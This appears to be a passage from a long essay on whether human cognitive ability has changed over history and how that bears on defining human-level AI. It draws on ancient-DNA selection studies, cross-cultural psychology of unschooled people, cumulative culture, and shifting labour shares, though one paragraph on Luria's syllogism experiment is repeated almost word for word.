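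Artefacts are weak evidence of what individuals could do, because they set a minimum for ancient ability but no maximum. An engraved piece of ochre proves that somebody could engrave it, but the absence of engraved ochre proves very little. Most of what people made was wood, hide or fibre, which rots, and people rarely make things they have no use for or have never seen. An archaeologist who had only the rubbish from 1726 and 2026 might conclude that human intelligence had risen enormously in between.

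### Shrinking brains and accumulating mutations

Two well-known claims hold that people have become less able since ancient times. The first is based on a study of skulls, *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), in which Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed nearly a thousand fossil and modern skulls to find when the trend in brain size changed. They found two periods of growth in the distant past and a sharp decrease that began about 3,000 years ago. By analogy with ants, they suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge stored in the group and so did not need such large brains.

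Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022, in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years. Only 23 came from around the time of the supposed decrease, and they were from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. Villmoare and Grabowski found no decrease 3,000 years ago, and little change since our species appeared. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk, and that the open questions are when and why.

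Even a real decrease in brain volume would be weak evidence of a decrease in ability. Among living people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ is only about 0.24, according to a 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues. If average brain volume fell by a tenth, roughly one standard deviation among adults today, that correlation would predict a loss of less than four IQ points, and only if it applies between eras as it does among people alive today.

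The other claim comes from genetics. Gerald Crabtree, a biologist at Stanford, argued in *Our fragile intellect* (2013) that intelligence depends on 2,000 to 5,000 genes, any of which a random mutation can damage. He thought that natural selection removed such mutations among hunter-gatherers, for whom a lapse of judgement was often fatal, but that it weakened once farming and cities made such lapses less dangerous. He estimated that everyone alive today carries at least two harmful mutations that arose in the past 3,000 years, and he wagered that an average Athenian of 1000 BC would be among the brightest people we know.

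Crabtree had no measurements of ancient ability, and his critics rejected his account of selection. Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist in Dublin, replied in *Genetic entropy and the human intellect* (2013) that selection keeps removing harmful mutations, because people who carry many of them have fewer surviving children on average. New mutations arise in every generation, but the total rises only if selection becomes weaker, and Crabtree had not shown that it did. Farmers and townspeople also had to plan, bargain and get along with their neighbours, and those who did so badly presumably raised fewer children.

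### Gene variants over 10,000 years

Ancient DNA allows a more direct check. Geneticists can extract it from old bones and measure how common a gene variant was at different dates. Until recently, most of them expected to find little change. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, the Harvard geneticist David Reich explained one reason. The ancestors of Europeans and East Asians separated 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, yet almost no variant is universal in one group and absent from the other. If selection had been strong and steady since then, there would be many such variants.

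Reich's laboratory has now published the largest test of that expectation. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people and 6,438 modern people. The ancient people lived in Europe and neighbouring parts of the Middle East within the past 18,000 years, and the data for 10,016 of them were newly reported.

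The main difficulty is migration. Farmers from Anatolia and later herders from the steppe moved into Europe and mixed with the people already there, or replaced them. Any variant that was common among the newcomers became more common in Europe, whether or not it helped anyone to survive. Akbari and colleagues therefore fitted this equation for each of 9.7 million variants:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *s* × *t* + *g*

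Here *p* is the frequency of the variant in a person's population, *a* is a constant and *t* is the date when the person lived. The term *g* predicts the frequency from the person's genetic similarity to everybody else in the sample, so it accounts for the effects of ancestry. If the equation fits significantly better when *s* is not zero, the variant's frequency has risen or fallen by more than ancestry can explain, which is evidence of selection.

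By this test, selection very probably acted on 479 separate places in the genome, whereas the largest earlier study found 21. Selection in a consistent direction accounts for only about 2% of all the changes in the frequency of genetic variants. The rest came from migration, chance and selection that kept changing direction.

Mental abilities depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, most of them too small to detect one at a time. Researchers therefore combine them into a polygenic score. They first measure how strongly each variant goes with a trait in a large group of living people. They then add up the variants that a person carries, each multiplied by that measured effect:

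score = sum of (copies of the variant, 0, 1 or 2 × measured effect)

Akbari and colleagues took the effects from 563 such studies of living people of European ancestry and ran three tests on each. The first checked whether the average score rose or fell over time by more than ancestry and chance predict. The second repeated this using only the direction of each effect, since sizes measured today may not carry over to ancient populations. The third checked whether variants with a larger effect on the trait had also undergone stronger selection. All three tests were significant for 44 of the 563 studies.

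The table gives the results Akbari and colleagues report for five of the scores. The two middle columns are in standard deviations of the score among people today.

| Score for | Change in 10,000 years | Change using only the direction of each effect | Correlation between effect and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test performance | +0.74 | +0.70 | +0.13 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.15 |
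| Household income | +1.12 | +1.20 | +0.22 |
| Smoking | −0.68 | −0.72 | −0.19 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 | −0.97 | −0.14 |

The score for cognitive performance rose by a measured 0.74 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12, so the plausible range is about 0.5 to just under 1. The podcast's introduction describes the rise as "roughly a full standard deviation". Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then has been close to zero.

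Migration probably didn't produce this result. A simple comparison of dates and scores suggested an enormous change in the genetic score for height, but the change disappeared once Akbari and colleagues allowed for ancestry. They repeated the analysis for years of schooling using genetic effects measured in East Asia, where the history of migration was different, and found the trend again. They also found it using studies that compare members of the same family, which separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of the family's circumstances, but this evidence was much weaker because those studies are small.

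*Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (Kuijpers, Domínguez-Andrés and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and smaller study, found a similar trend in 827 ancient Europeans. Their scores for intelligence were flat or slightly falling before farming and rose afterwards, with the largest jumps at the arrival of farming and between the ancient and modern samples. Migration may explain much of the first jump, because the study didn't correct for ancestry as Akbari and colleagues did. Kuijpers and colleagues warn that the poorer quality of ancient DNA could explain part of the second.

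### What did selection favour?

The genetic score for smoking has fallen over 10,000 years, but nobody in Europe smoked tobacco until the sixteenth century. Selection can't have acted on smoking, so it must have acted on something else that the same variants influence. The same could be true of the score for intelligence test performance. Akbari and colleagues stress that researchers measured the variants' effects in industrial societies, and that test scores, income and years of schooling could not have been measured in the preliterate societies where most of the selection took place.

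The researchers tried to narrow down what selection had favoured but couldn't. Variants that affect schooling through cognitive skills and variants that affect it in other ways both showed trends, and the two didn't differ significantly. The score for brain volume showed no trend, so it doesn't support the idea that evolution shrank European brains 3,000 years ago. Many of the variants associated with higher test scores today are also associated with less body fat and a lower risk of diabetes, so selection on metabolism could have raised the score for intelligence as a by-product.

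The trend isn't a law of human evolution either. In Iceland over the past century, selection lowered the score for years of schooling.

The results also don't settle the dispute with Crabtree. The score for intelligence rose during the period when he expected decline, but such scores are made up of fairly common variants, and he was concerned with new mutations, most of which are rare. To test his claim, researchers would need to count rare damaging mutations in ancient and modern genomes.

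Modern polygenic scores are also hard to apply to ancient people because the variants researchers measure are often only markers, which people tend to inherit together with a nearby variant that has the real effect. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks points out in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that these patterns of joint inheritance differ between populations, including past ones. A marker that predicts test scores in modern Britain may have predicted nothing in Bronze Age Anatolia. For this reason, Hawks thinks polygenic scores may be bad estimators of real differences between populations.

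These scores for "intelligence" also combine abilities with different evolutionary histories. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (Casten, Koomar and colleagues, 2026) divided a score for cognitive performance into parts. One part came from stretches of DNA, less than 0.1% of the genome, that changed quickly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees but before they split from those of Neanderthals. In a sample of 350 American children, this part predicted spoken language skills, such as repeating sentences, but not non-verbal IQ.

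Casten and colleagues then calculated the scores of 3,244 ancient West Eurasians who lived between about 18,800 and 150 years ago. The general part of the score rose over time, as in the study by Akbari and colleagues, though the two studies draw on overlapping collections of ancient DNA. The language part stayed level, possibly because the same variants affect brain growth before birth, so any that improved language may also have made births more difficult.

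The finding suggests that people at the end of the ice age had the same genetic capacity for spoken language as people today. It is tentative, because the link with language looked strong in the 350 children but much weaker in larger samples. Casten and colleagues also scored ten Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group. They scored above modern people on the language part of the score and three standard deviations below them on the general part. Casten and colleagues advise caution about that comparison too, because a score built from living people becomes less reliable for more distant populations.

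### No comparison between living peoples

Akbari and colleagues studied one region over time. They didn't compare West Eurasians with anyone else, and their study provides no evidence that any living population is more or less intelligent than another. According to *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, an announcement from the Broad Institute, which was involved in the study, the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier". The same selection may have happened elsewhere, and Reich expects that it often did. Hawks describes a preprint from the same laboratory that found a similar pattern of selection in 1,800 genomes from eastern Eurasia. Ancient DNA survives poorly in hot climates, so nobody has a comparable series for Africa.

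Despite the missing data, some writers argue that human groups differ in so many ways that they must also differ genetically in intelligence. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer (2026), in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*, calls this argument "scientifically empty". The fact that groups differ in many ways doesn't show that genes cause any particular difference.

### From a genetic score to IQ points

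A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in a polygenic score is not a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in intelligence, because the score predicts test results only weakly. If the correlation between score and trait is *r*, a person whose score is one standard deviation higher will on average be *r* standard deviations higher in the trait:

expected difference in IQ points = 15 × *r* × difference in score

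In the 350 children whom Casten and colleagues studied, the full score for cognitive performance had a correlation of 0.22 with the main measure of language ability, so it explained about 5% of the variation in that measure. Language ability isn't the same as IQ, but larger studies give similar figures. In a 2018 genetic study of educational attainment, James Lee and colleagues reported scores that explained 7 to 10% of the variation in cognitive performance, a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.32.

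With these correlations, one standard deviation of the score corresponds to 3.3 to 4.7 IQ points, so the change of 0.74 standard deviations over ten millennia corresponds to 2.4 to 3.5 points. A baby from 8000 BC with the average score for its time, raised today, would have an expected IQ at about the 41st to 44th percentile.

The twentieth-century rise in test scores was roughly ten times as large and took a hundredth of the time, with scores gaining the same 2.4 to 3.5 points about every decade.

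The genetic change could be larger than this calculation suggests, because today's scores capture only some of the genes that matter. If half of the variation in IQ among people today is genetic, and all the genetic influences together shifted by 0.74 of their own standard deviation, the change would be about eight IQ points (15 × 0.74 × √0.5). It could be larger still, because errors in the measured effects can hide part of a real trend. It could also be smaller, or zero, if the variants had different effects in ancient environments or if selection favoured only a healthier metabolism.

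The farmer of 1300 is a much easier case than a forager of 8000 BC. Only 700 years separate him from us, and the trend had almost stopped by then. Even if the score had kept rising at its average rate over the 10,000 years, a baby born in his village would have an expected disadvantage of about a fifth of an IQ point, which is less than test norms drifted in a single year of the twentieth century.

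## How much of a person's ability comes from schooling and the society around them?

Psychologists have tested living farmers, herders and hunters who never went to school. Since we can't test people from past societies, these studies are the nearest available evidence of how those people would have done.

Living societies are an imperfect substitute for past ones. A herder in Namibia today may cook in a steel pot, sell cattle for cash and have cousins at school. Her society also differs from a medieval European village, which had a priest who could read, written rents and a market town within a day's walk. Tests of living people can therefore show how far scores depend on experiences the farmer never had, but not what he would have scored.

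Most psychologists have studied neither group. Jeffrey Arnett calculated in 2008 that 96% of the people in studies from six leading American journals came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan called such people "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They found that WEIRD people are often at one extreme of the human range, so results from them are a poor guide to everybody else. Definitions of human-level AI are similarly skewed. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines only with adults who have an upper secondary education, which excludes most people who have ever lived.

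### White bears and firewood

In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to remote villages in Uzbekistan, where the state was forcing farmers into collective farms and opening schools. He compared illiterate peasants with people from the same region who had started helping to run a collective farm or had a year or two of schooling. Soviet critics accused him of insulting the Uzbeks, and his full account, *Cognitive Development*, came out only in the 1970s.

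Luria showed people pictures of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which three were alike. The expected answer leaves out the log, because the others are tools. Of 26 illiterate peasants, 21 grouped things by how people use them together, so they kept the log with the saw that cuts it. When Luria told one peasant that another man had put the three tools together, the peasant replied that the man probably had plenty of firewood. All 12 young people with a year or two of schooling grouped the objects by category.

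Luria also posed syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two statements. He told the villagers that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there are. One man said he didn't know. He said he had seen a black bear and no others, and that each place has its own animals.

People without schooling can draw conclusions from unfamiliar statements, but they haven't learned at school to accept a statement for the sake of argument. Luria told unschooled peasants that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what color the bears there are. One man replied that he didn't know and had only ever seen a black bear. Luria concluded that unschooled peasants reason well about things they have experienced but don't draw conclusions from words alone.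 The man's answer is sensible, though, if he took the question to be about real bears, since he had only a stranger's word for what lives in Novaya Zemlya. Some villagers did answer "white" when Luria asked them to go only by what he had said. In 2005, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris found that unschooled Brazilian adults reasoned much better from unfamiliar statements when the problem was set on another planet.

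The people Luria compared differed in more than schooling. Those who helped run a collective farm may already have been unusual, and peasants had good reason to be guarded with officials' guests during collectivisation. Still, his interviews support Flynn's explanation of rising test scores, because Luria recorded real people giving the kind of answer Flynn imagined from a boy who says that dogs are for hunting rabbits.

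### How would a fool do it?

In Liberia, Michael Cole, John Gay, Joseph Glick and Donald Sharp ran similar experiments among the Kpelle, who grow rice, and published the results in *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (1971). They asked adults to sort twenty familiar objects, which the researchers classed as foods, clothes, tools and cooking utensils. Many unschooled adults paired objects by use, putting the knife with the orange because a knife cuts an orange. Glick later said that people explained that a wise man sorts things this way. When an exasperated researcher asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the objects by category, with foods in one pile and tools in another.

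The researchers also read out lists of words several times and asked people to recall them. Schooled Kpelle recalled more each time and grouped the words by category, while unschooled Kpelle barely improved. But when the researchers worked the same items into a story, or gave the categories as cues, unschooled people remembered them well. They lacked a technique for memorising lists that have no point, which pupils practise for years. Kpelle adults were far more accurate than Americans at estimating how many cups of rice a bowl held, a task from their own lives.

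School also teaches people to read, so literacy might explain any of these differences. Sylvia Scribner and Cole separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai, also in Liberia, who have their own script. Vai men learn it from a friend or relative, outside school, and use it for letters and accounts. *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reported that men who could read only Vai did no better than illiterate men at sorting by category or solving syllogisms, so learning to read doesn't by itself produce the habits that tests reward. Literacy in Vai brought narrower advantages, such as explaining a game clearly to somebody who wasn't there, as a letter-writer has to. Schooling in English had broader effects, mainly on how well people could explain their answers.

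### Two kinds of knowledge in a Kenyan village

Robert Sternberg and colleagues examined whether children who did best on school-type tests also knew most about village life, as would be expected if a general mental ability lay behind both. They studied 85 children aged 12 to 15 in western Kenya. Nearly all the children had parasitic infections, and they used herbal medicines on themselves or others about once a week. The researchers tested whether the children could identify the herbs and knew where they came from, what they treated and how much to take. *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (2001) reports that scores on this test had either almost no correlation or a negative one with measures of academic ability and achievement, even after adjusting for family wealth and status.

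Sternberg's *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World* (2002) reports that children's knowledge of herbs correlated negatively with their vocabulary scores and did not correlate with their scores on Raven's matrices. The likely reason for the negative correlation is that a child who studies hard has less time to learn about herbs. Most of these children leave school early and will farm for a living, so many families put more effort into teaching them local knowledge than into schoolwork.

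Sternberg argues that there is no clear line between testing what children have picked up, as the herb test does, and testing how well they think, because intelligence tests also measure acquired expertise. One test of herbs in one village can't establish Sternberg's general claim, but it does show that a ranking of children by school-type tests can fail, or even reverse, when the task comes from their own lives.

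A person can also solve a kind of problem in one setting and fail at it in another. Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann tested five children who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil. At their stalls, the children got 98% of the sums right. When the researchers later wrote out the same kinds of sums as bare arithmetic, the children got 37% right.

### Switching rules without a reason

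Psychologists have usually treated "executive function", the ability to control one's attention, hold information in mind and switch between rules, as universal, although they have rarely tested it outside societies where everybody goes to school. In *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave standard tests of it to 283 children and teenagers. Some were from the United Kingdom, and others were Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon who hunt, fish and grow crops, and whose teachers often don't share a language with them. The rest came from related communities in the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola, where some children go to a good school and others to none.

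In one task, a child sorts cards by colour and then has to sort them by shape. Nearly all British children can switch by the age of five. Among children over ten, none in the British group and only one of 41 in the schooled Kunene group kept to the old rule, compared with six of 31 Tsimane children and seven of 20 unschooled Kunene children. Kroupin and colleagues cite an older experiment with a similar result among Kpelle adults. All of them sorted a set of cards once, but 35% never found a second way to sort them and 84% never found a third, despite unlimited time and repeated explanations.

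All the British children and 91% of the schooled Kunene children could repeat at least two words in reverse order. Half of the Tsimane children did not do this, even after up to four explanations with examples. The paper's figures for the unschooled Kunene children are inconsistent, but these children clearly did much worse than their schooled neighbours.

How well children recalled words in the order they were read out also depended on where they lived. Only seven of 207 children outside Britain recalled more than four words, compared with 27 of 76 children in Britain, who were younger on average. The Kunene and Tsimane results suggest that memory for digits may depend partly on a technique, such as silently rehearsing the list, that everybody in industrial countries had already learned by the 1920s. This could be why memory for digits has stayed constant in those countries for 85 years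 and looks like a fixed human capacity.

Taken at face value, the card results would mean that a third of unschooled Kunene children over ten have less self-control than British five-year-olds. Kroupin and colleagues think this is absurd, because ten-year-olds in Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings. Henrich, who oversaw the study, told the Harvard Gazette (*Taking a second look at executive function*, 2025) that the region offers "a kind of natural experiment". That overstates the evidence a little, because nobody assigned children to schools at random, and families that send their children to school may differ from families that don't. The paper itself describes the causal role of schooling as unconfirmed.

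Other psychologists objected. Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026), in *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, argued that tests developed in the West aren't valid measures of executive function elsewhere. Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalysed the data and found that the tests do measure something useful. Scores rose with age in every group, including children who had never been to school. Among children at school, those with higher scores tended to be better at reading and mathematics, often even when they had the same number of years of schooling.

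In their *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum* (2026), Kroupin and colleagues accepted that executive function can be partly universal and partly cultural. They pointed out that mathematics, like card sorting, consists of handling arbitrary symbols by arbitrary rules, so performance on the two should be correlated. They also defended unfamiliar tests, because a Himba girl who herds goats today may be in a classroom next year and need the skills they measure. Both sides agree that different experiences probably explain most of the gap between the groups. A test can therefore rank children well within one society and still be misleading about differences between societies.

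### Why "culture-fair" tests weren't

Test designers have known since the 1930s that vocabulary questions favour people who have been to school, so they made tests without words. Raven's matrices (1938) consist only of patterns, and in 1949 the psychologist Raymond Cattell published a set of visual puzzles that he first called "culture free" and later "culture fair".

But the Flynn effect was especially large on puzzles like these, which is hard to explain if culture doesn't affect how people do on them. Sternberg considers this the best evidence that abstract reasoning tests measure acquired expertise, perhaps even more than vocabulary tests do.

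Removing familiar content from a test also requires children to reason with abstract rules that serve no purpose in the world, and schools give them a great deal of practice at that, as Richland and Zhao (2023) point out in *Measuring the building blocks of everyday cognition*. A person who takes a matrix test also has to know that a row of drawings can form a sequence, that only one answer is right, and that a stranger may ask a question when he already knows the answer. Pupils learn all this in their first years at school.

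A little teaching can considerably change how children score on reasoning tests. Sternberg and colleagues tested 358 schoolchildren in Tanzania, taught them relevant skills for five to ten minutes per test, and tested them again. These children's scores rose more than those of 100 children who got no teaching. Their ranking also changed more. The correlation between first and second scores was about 0.8 without teaching and only 0.3 with it, so the first test was a poor guide to who would do well after being taught.

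### A graduate among hunters

Kroupin and colleagues imagine a Himba psychologist who regards herding as a basic mental skill, because herders must watch the herd, its weaker animals, the terrain and possible predators all day. She asks children in Boston to pasture a small herd for a day and finds that they do very badly.

Hunting depends more on knowledge than on strength. Earlier research cited in ASU News' *Measuring a lifespan of learning* (2020) found that hunters brought home the most food almost 20 years after their physical strength peaked. Among the Tsimane, the article reports, an average hunt lasts almost nine hours and covers more than 11 miles, and about a third of hunters come home without meat.

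More recent data suggest that people learn somewhat faster. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people in 40 places. The average hunter was most productive between the ages of 30 and 35 and hunted well for much of adulthood. Among the Tsimane, kill rates peak at 39, according to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (2017), a review of field studies. Gathering easier foods takes much less training. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) cites evidence that children of the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, often gather more calories in a day than an adult needs.

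Nobody seems to have tested a sample of university graduates on these tasks. A healthy 30-year-old accountant might carry as much as a Tsimane man of the same age, but she probably couldn't follow a track, recognise an animal's call or find her way home through the forest. She would likely be at or near the bottom of a norm-referenced scale based on Tsimane adults, and would score below many Tsimane ten-year-olds on a criterion-referenced list of foraging tasks.

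She might catch up faster than the long learning curve suggests. In 2002, Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe compared young Hadza who had spent years at boarding school with others who had stayed in the bush. The two groups were about equally good at digging for tubers and shooting arrows at a target. But the boarders had grown up among Hadza, and target shooting is only a small part of hunting.

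### People who changed societies

Charles Eastman, born in 1858, grew up as a hunter among the Santee Dakota and first went to school at 15. He graduated from Dartmouth College in 1887 and qualified as a doctor in Boston three years later.

The explorer Robert Peary brought Minik, an Inughuit boy of about seven, from northwest Greenland to New York in 1897. Minik grew up and went to school there. By the time he returned to Greenland in 1909, he had forgotten his language and didn't know how to hunt. He relearned the language and became a capable hunter.

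Such lives show that somebody from a foraging society can master what an industrial one teaches, but not how the average person would do, because we remember people like Eastman for their success. The schooled Kunene children are better evidence on that question, since nobody picked them for their achievements. They come from the same peoples as the unschooled children, yet all but one of the schooled children over ten could switch rules in the card task. The schooled children still recalled fewer words than British children and named far fewer animals and foods, so a good school in a rural area didn't close every gap.

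### Explorers who couldn't live where others did

Most of what a hunter or an accountant knows comes from other people. Researchers use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that cumulative culture explains why our species dominates the planet and that individual cleverness explains little of it. His evidence includes cases in which educated, well-equipped Europeans died in places where local people raised families.

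In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo and ate large amounts of it, but grew steadily weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing it seems to have made it safe, but the explorers missed steps whose purpose nobody could have explained to them. Burke and Wills died, while King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party came.

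All 129 men on Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition died after ice trapped their two ships near King William Island in the 1840s. Inuit had lived in the region for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and came to no harm.

These stories don't isolate the effect of local knowledge as neatly as Henrich suggests. Historians still argue about whether vitamin deficiency killed Burke and Wills, who were also exhausted and malnourished, and Burke had driven off some of the people who tried to help. More than a hundred of Franklin's men were still alive when they abandoned the ships, far more than the local game could have fed however well they hunted. Amundsen had a crew of six. The stories do support the weaker claim that a few intelligent adults can't replace generations of local knowledge in the weeks before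 they starve.

### Did Tasmanians lose their skills?

If a society's abilities depend on what people learn from each other, a group that is too small might lose them. Henrich made this argument about Tasmania in a 2004 paper, *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans came, Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded, without the bone tools, fitted clothing or boomerangs of mainland peoples, and they didn't eat fish with scales. Yet archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones on the island that are several thousand years old.

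In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in a population of *N* people. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then somebody makes a lucky improvement. The average skill then changes in each generation by

change = −*a* + *b* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

where *a* is how much skill a typical copy loses and *b* is how much copies vary. More people means more chances of a lucky improvement. The two effects balance when ln *N* = *a* ÷ *b* − 0.577. If *a* is eight times *b*, a population needs about 1,700 people to keep the skill. If the skill is harder to copy and *a* is nine times *b*, it needs about 4,600. Estimates of Tasmania's population before the Europeans came are often around 4,000, so in this model complicated techniques would decay there while simple ones survived.

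Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians may not have needed the missing tools. Foragers tend to have more elaborate equipment where food is harder to obtain and failure is more dangerous, and the Tasmanians had seals, shellfish and wallabies. If they stopped fishing because seal meat was fattier, they hadn't become less able. Krist Vaesen and colleagues added in 2016 that population size is only weakly linked to complex technology among recent foragers, and that the model connecting the two depends on everyone copying the best performer. There is fairly good evidence that the Tasmanians gave up these techniques, but much weaker evidence that they were unable to maintain them.

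A clearer case comes from Minik's own people, the Inughuit. In the nineteenth century, the few hundred Inughuit had no kayaks or bows and arrows, although both would have been very useful. According to their oral history, an epidemic had killed the older people who knew how to make them. The others had the capacity to learn but nobody to learn from until the 1860s, when migrants arrived from Baffin Island and the Inughuit learned to make both again.

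### Alone, equipped, or together

"What humans can do" might mean what one person can do unaided, what one person can do with inherited tools and knowledge, or what a whole society can do. Multiplication shows how much these differ. Hardly anyone can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head. A twelve-year-old with a pencil can do it in a few minutes, using a system of numerals that took centuries to develop. A society with a computer industry can do it billions of times a second.

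Completely unaided ability is hard to observe, because people also learn language and counting from others. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2008 that Pirahã adults could lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread in front of them, but made mistakes with larger numbers when they had to remember the quantity. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for keeping track of amounts.

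No individual can do what a society does. Around 2009, the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to copy an electric toaster that sold for less than £4, starting from raw materials and smelting the iron himself. The project took months and cost more than £1,000, and his toaster failed within seconds of being plugged in.

Unaided ability has probably changed least since 1300, while what a society can do has changed enormously. A definition of AGI that compares a machine with the whole workforce therefore probably sets a faster-moving target than one that compares it with a single educated person.

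### Is intelligence mostly in civilisation?

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, "externalized as our civilization" in books, tools, institutions and other people. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had much the same brain as one born today, but would never have learned to read and would have met few mentally demanding problems. Chollet added that most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing exceptional, because their circumstances limit them. If so, a single very intelligent machine would face the same limits, and Chollet therefore argued against the idea that a machine slightly cleverer than people could rapidly make itself far cleverer.

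We can test his claim by holding one factor fixed and changing the other. When inborn capacity stays the same and society changes, performance changes a great deal. Luria's young villagers sorted objects in a new way after only a year or two of school, and test scores have risen over the past century by far more than the estimated effect of 10,000 years of genetic change.

Raising a chimpanzee among humans keeps the society fixed and changes the brain. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their Florida home, much like a child. After years of training, she could say about four words. Apes have the wrong vocal anatomy for speech, and others have since learned a hundred or more signs, but none has come close to an ordinary schoolchild. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that a rapid gain in machine intelligence is possible, wrote in a 2017 reply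 to Chollet that chimpanzees can live in the middle of human civilisation and still can't use it.

Intelligence therefore can't be divided into a share from the brain and a share from civilisation, just as a field's area can't be divided into a share from its length and a share from its width. Chollet is right that civilisation explains the differences between periods of history, because brains hardly changed while societies did. He is wrong if he means that brains don't matter, since the difference between a child and a chimpanzee raised in the same house is almost entirely biological. His argument about machines depends on the comparison between child and chimpanzee, because a machine need not have a brain like ours.

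"Civilisation" also isn't a single quantity that some people have more of than others. Burke and Wills set out from Melbourne with about 20 tonnes of supplies and the British Empire's science to draw on, but the Yandruwandha knew more about how to survive at Cooper Creek.

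## Does "most economically valuable work" mean the same thing in different economies?

Some definitions of human-level AI measure machines against the work that people do for pay, which avoids asking what a person could have done with different schooling. The best-known example is OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed something similar in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), where he suggested replacing Turing's conversation game with an "employment test". In a passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces, he wrote that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Researchers could then measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably.

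The sample jobs Nilsson showed in a lecture included convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ranked the employment test as harder than having a robot earn a university degree. But neither Nilsson nor OpenAI specified which year's jobs they meant, and the jobs people ordinarily do have changed almost completely in two centuries.

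### The same test in 1800, 1950 and today

In 1800, about three-quarters of American workers farmed, according to estimates by the economic historian Thomas Weiss. A machine that did most of the valuable work in that economy would have had to plough, reap, milk cows and clear land, but it would have needed to do almost none of the work now done in offices.

By 1950, only about one American worker in eight farmed. To do most economically valuable work then, a machine would have needed to run a lathe, take dictation, connect telephone calls and add up long columns of figures. It wouldn't have needed to write software, because hardly anyone did. Today it would need to write software, manage staff, treat patients, teach and sell, but it wouldn't need to operate a telephone switchboard.

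According to Hicks's *Share of US labor force working in agriculture*, the farm share fell from 64% in 1840 to 27% in 1920 and 1.5% in 2000. Hicks, a philosopher, posted these figures on his blog without showing where they come from, but they fit better-documented work. The economist Robert Gordon, quoted in A Wealth of Common Sense's *The U.S. Labor Force Over the Past 150 Years* (2025), found that more than half of American men farmed in 1870. Voronoi's *The share of the labor force employed in agriculture has shifted dramatically* describes the same change in Western Europe, where farming employed most workers in countries such as France and Italy for most of their history and now employs fewer than one in ten.

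The work people do can differ as much between two countries in a single year as it does within one country across two centuries. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, has reported that more than two-thirds of people in poor countries worked in agriculture, compared with fewer than 5% in rich ones. The same machine could therefore do most of the work in one country and very little in another.

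### Old weights and new weights

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem. They track the price of a basket of goods, weighting each good by how much people spend on it, but spending habits change. A Laspeyres index keeps the old basket and measures what it would cost today to live as people used to. A Paasche index uses the new basket and measures what today's way of life would have cost in the past. Both are valid, but they can give quite different rates of inflation from the same prices.

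A definition of AGI based on work needs a basket too. Its task basket is the set of tasks, with weights, that stands for "work", and a machine's score is

share of work a machine can do = sum of (weight of each task × share of that task the machine can do)

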